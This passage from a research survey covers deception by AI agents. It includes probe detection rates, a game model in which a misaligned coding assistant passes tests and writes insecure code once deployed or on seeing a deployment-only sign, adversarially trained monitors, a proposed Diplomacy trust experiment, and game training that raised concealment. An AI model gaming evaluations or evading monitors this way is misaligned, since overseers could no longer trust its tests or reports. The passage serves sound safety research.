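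The form of deception also differs. Across the nine models in *AgentDecept*, the judge classified 414 cases of deception. About 83% were false statements, 17% were concealment and fewer than 1% were equivocation. In Among Us, Milkowski and Weninger found equivocation far more common than falsehoods, possibly because crewmates can question a suspicious claim, while a user often sees only the agent's report. The studies also used different models and definitions. Still, a detector trained to recognise evasive answers in Among Us might miss a confident false report.

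*AgentDecept* tested its falsification probe, which had an AUROC of 0.979, on 332 of Gemini's runs, 37 of which contained a falsification. At the threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 7 of the 37 (18.9%). At a threshold that flagged 5%, it caught all 37.

With so few cases, the true rate at the strict threshold could be between about 10% and 34%. The runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs that set off an alarm could be higher than 1%. The Diplomacy detector CTRL-D had a similar weakness, since it raised few false alarms but missed most lies.

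### Tests as a game

An agent may also behave differently because it knows it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues therefore argue that developers should analyse a test as a game between an evaluator and an AI system that may be trying to pass. In their example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and, if it never deliberately writes insecure code in them, deploys it for 10,000 uses. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it prefers to write insecure code once deployed.

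A misaligned assistant that wrote insecure code at random in 1% of tasks would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a pass would be very reassuring. But an assistant that can recognise tests will always pass them, so a pass would provide no information about its aims.

If the assistant can't tell tests from real use, it must choose a single probability *p* of writing insecure code in both. Suppose that each piece of insecure code in real use is worth 1 to the assistant and everything else is worth 0. Its expected payoff is

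(1 − *p*)^1000 × 10,000*p*,

which is highest when *p* = 1/1,001. The assistant then passes 37% of the time and, if deployed, writes insecure code about ten times. After a pass, the company should lower its estimate that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to 0.37/(1 + 0.37), or 27%. Realistic tests still help, but far less than the first calculation suggests.

Tests can stop helping if real use sometimes contains a sign that never appears in a test. Suppose the assistant sees such a sign in 1% of uses. Its best strategy is to write secure code until it sees one, so it passes any number of tests and then writes insecure code about 100 times. The Learned Deviator in Diplomacy similarly kept its agreements until it could safely break one. A model that recognises Diplomacy also has a clear sign that it isn't doing real work, so honest play would be weak evidence of honesty elsewhere.

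Kovařík and colleagues present these models as simple illustrations. In most of them, the evaluator recognises all bad behaviour. They add a version in which the assistant can also do harm that looks like compliance. In that version, a misaligned assistant never truly complies.

### Training a monitor against the agent

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, turned oversight into a game and trained both sides. An agent performs a task, and an evaluator rewards it after seeing only part of what it did. A monitor reads the full record and either accuses the agent of deception or reports that it found none. A fixed verifier then checks the monitor's claim and assigns a score *V*:

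- +*c* if the monitor correctly exposes deception
- 0 if it correctly reports that there was none
- −*c* if it is wrong

The monitor tries to maximise *V*. The agent tries to maximise its reward from the evaluator minus *λV*, where *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent is honest and the monitor accurate in every equilibrium of the kind they define. A correct claim deserves a score at least *c* higher than an incorrect one, so verifier errors smaller than *c*/2 cannot make the incorrect claim score higher. The result can still hold with errors that small, provided the remaining penalty outweighs the gains from deception.

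The agent and the monitor are both trained by reinforcement learning, and the monitor is updated faster so that it can keep up with new kinds of deception. The monitor has to identify the deceptive act, quote evidence and explain how the evidence shows the deception. A program checks that the quotations appear in the record, and the verifier judges whether they support the accusation.

The researchers used three kinds of task. In the first, an agent plays a professional who has a mistake or a secret aim to hide from a user who asks about it. In the second, it answers questions with access to a forbidden tool that gives the correct answers. In the third, it shops online with access to two restricted tools. The table shows the results for an agent based on Qwen3-8B, where "honest success" means completing the task without using a forbidden tool.

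| Training method | Deception in role-play | Forbidden tool use in question answering | Honest success in question answering | Honest success in shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 31% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 80% | 37% | 35% | 77% |
| Same monitor design, but untrained | 97% | 25% | 38% | 81% |
| Trained monitor | 7% | 0% | 47% | 86% |
| Trained monitor, smaller model | 6% | 0% | 48% | 85% |

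Fixed monitors caught simple deception early in training. The agent then by chance produced wordings that the monitors missed, and training reinforced those. This resembles the professionals' problem with Libratus, where exploiting a weakness also exposed it for repair.

The last row is promising because a monitor with 3 billion parameters checked an agent with 8 billion. But the verifier was another copy of Qwen3-8B, so the weaker model did not oversee the agent alone. Li and colleagues estimate the verifier's error at about 0.18*c*, well within the limit, but that figure appears to be an average over many claims, and the proof requires a limit on the worst error. The monitor also read the full record, which would not help it detect deception that leaves no trace there.

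### An experiment with a self-interested ally

Diplomacy could test a person's judgement of a stronger agent more directly. The following design is an illustration, not a published study.

A novice plays Austria and an AI ally plays Italy, while copies of another program fill the other five seats. The ally is a planning program like Cicero. It logs its planned orders before each message, then sends the message it predicts will most help its own score. It has no instruction to lie and no filter to keep its messages consistent with its plans. Each season, the ally promises certain moves and suggests orders for the novice that depend on those moves. The novice then records whether they will rely on the promise.

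This would meet all four requirements for a testbed if matches played beforehand confirm that the ally is more skilled. The researchers randomly assign each novice to one of four conditions.

| | No warnings | Warnings about suspicious promises |
|---|---|---|
| Ally cares only about its own score | A | B |
| Ally shares the novice's score and must keep its promises | C | D |

The warnings come from a weaker program that sees the board and the messages but not the ally's plans. Novices know that both kinds of ally exist but not which one they have. Each novice plays only once.

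The main outcome, compared between conditions A and B, is the share of sincere promises that novices rely on minus the share of insincere promises they rely on. A promise is insincere if it contradicts the plan logged when the ally sent it. Someone who trusts every promise or none of them scores zero. Conditions C and D are controls that show whether warnings also discourage people from accepting honest help.

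The researchers would record final supply centres separately from promises that the ally broke after changing its plan. They would also ask novices to predict the ally's moves before and after each message. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) supports measuring beliefs in this way. It compared five measures of deception and found that belief misalignment correlated most strongly with human ratings, at 0.788.

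For the sample size, suppose that each game has ten promises and two are insincere. Novices rely on 80% of sincere promises in both conditions, and warnings reduce their reliance on insincere ones from 60% to 40%. The main score then rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Suppose also that decisions by the same novice have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the score from one game is roughly

*v* = (0.24 × 1.2)/2 + (0.16 × 2.4)/8 = 0.192.

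The first term comes from the insincere promises and the second from the sincere ones. The factors 1.2 and 2.4 allow for the correlation. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a two-tailed test at the 5% level, each condition needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*v* / 0.2² ≈ 76 games.

Four conditions would take 304 games, or about 500 hours of play with ten-minute turns. In conditions C and D, the same number of games could show a drop in reliance on honest promises from 80% to about 70%.

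The estimate depends heavily on how often the ally lies. If only 5% of its promises were insincere, close to the rate of lies in Peskov and colleagues' games, each condition would need about 206 games. Cicero broke commitments in fewer than 1% of its messages to people, so researchers should measure the ally's rate in a pilot study first. Players in Diplomacy would see each betrayal at the end of the turn, much sooner than most users of working agents would discover one.

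### Training agents to win by deceit

If the ally rarely lied, researchers might be tempted to train a language model to win through conversation. The model could then carry deception learned in the game into other work.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate winning play in three hidden-role games, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for winning. They also tested the model on AI-LieDar, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from the person it is talking to.

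Outright lies on AI-LieDar fell from 62% of conversations before training to 47% after imitation and 31% after 240 steps of reinforcement learning. But during the reinforcement learning, concealment and equivocation rose from 27% to 45%, and the share of truthful answers did not change significantly. When the model played the hidden side in the games, it also stated known falsehoods less often but accused players it knew to be innocent more often. Such accusations are harder to disprove from the record, so training made the model's deception harder for an overseer to check without making the model more honest.

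The model's skill at the game transferred less. After 180 training steps, its win rate on the hidden side rose from 52% to 74% against the opponent it trained with, but stayed at 37.5% against a new opponent. The evidence on AI-LieDar comes from one small model, which learned to play both sides. Training another copy only on the majority side would show whether practice at deceiving caused the change.

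*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* also found that fine-tuning on examples graded for deception did not significantly increase how often a model lied when it had an incentive, but did make its lies more successful in conversations without one. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) gives more reason for concern, because adding as little as 1% of misaligned examples to ordinary training data produced dishonest behaviour. This shows that the effects of a small amount of bad training can spread, but the examples were not games, so it does not show that game training has the same effect.

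Starace and colleagues argue that techniques for building false trust in games transfer directly to fraud and identity theft. They base this on similarities between methods in 18 papers and did not measure transfer in an experiment. They propose four levels of safeguards for research on deception. The second level covers extended deception in a bounded setting or with participants' consent, and it requires controls on access. The Diplomacy experiment would probably belong here. At the third level, researchers must develop ways to detect and limit any deceptive ability they create. A general-purpose model trained to win by lying could belong at this level.

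Olson and colleagues chose not to build a training system for LieCraft. Researchers who need a skilled deceiver can also reduce the risk by using a program that works only in one game. Pluribus, for example, learned to bluff at poker through self-play but has no way to deceive people outside the game.
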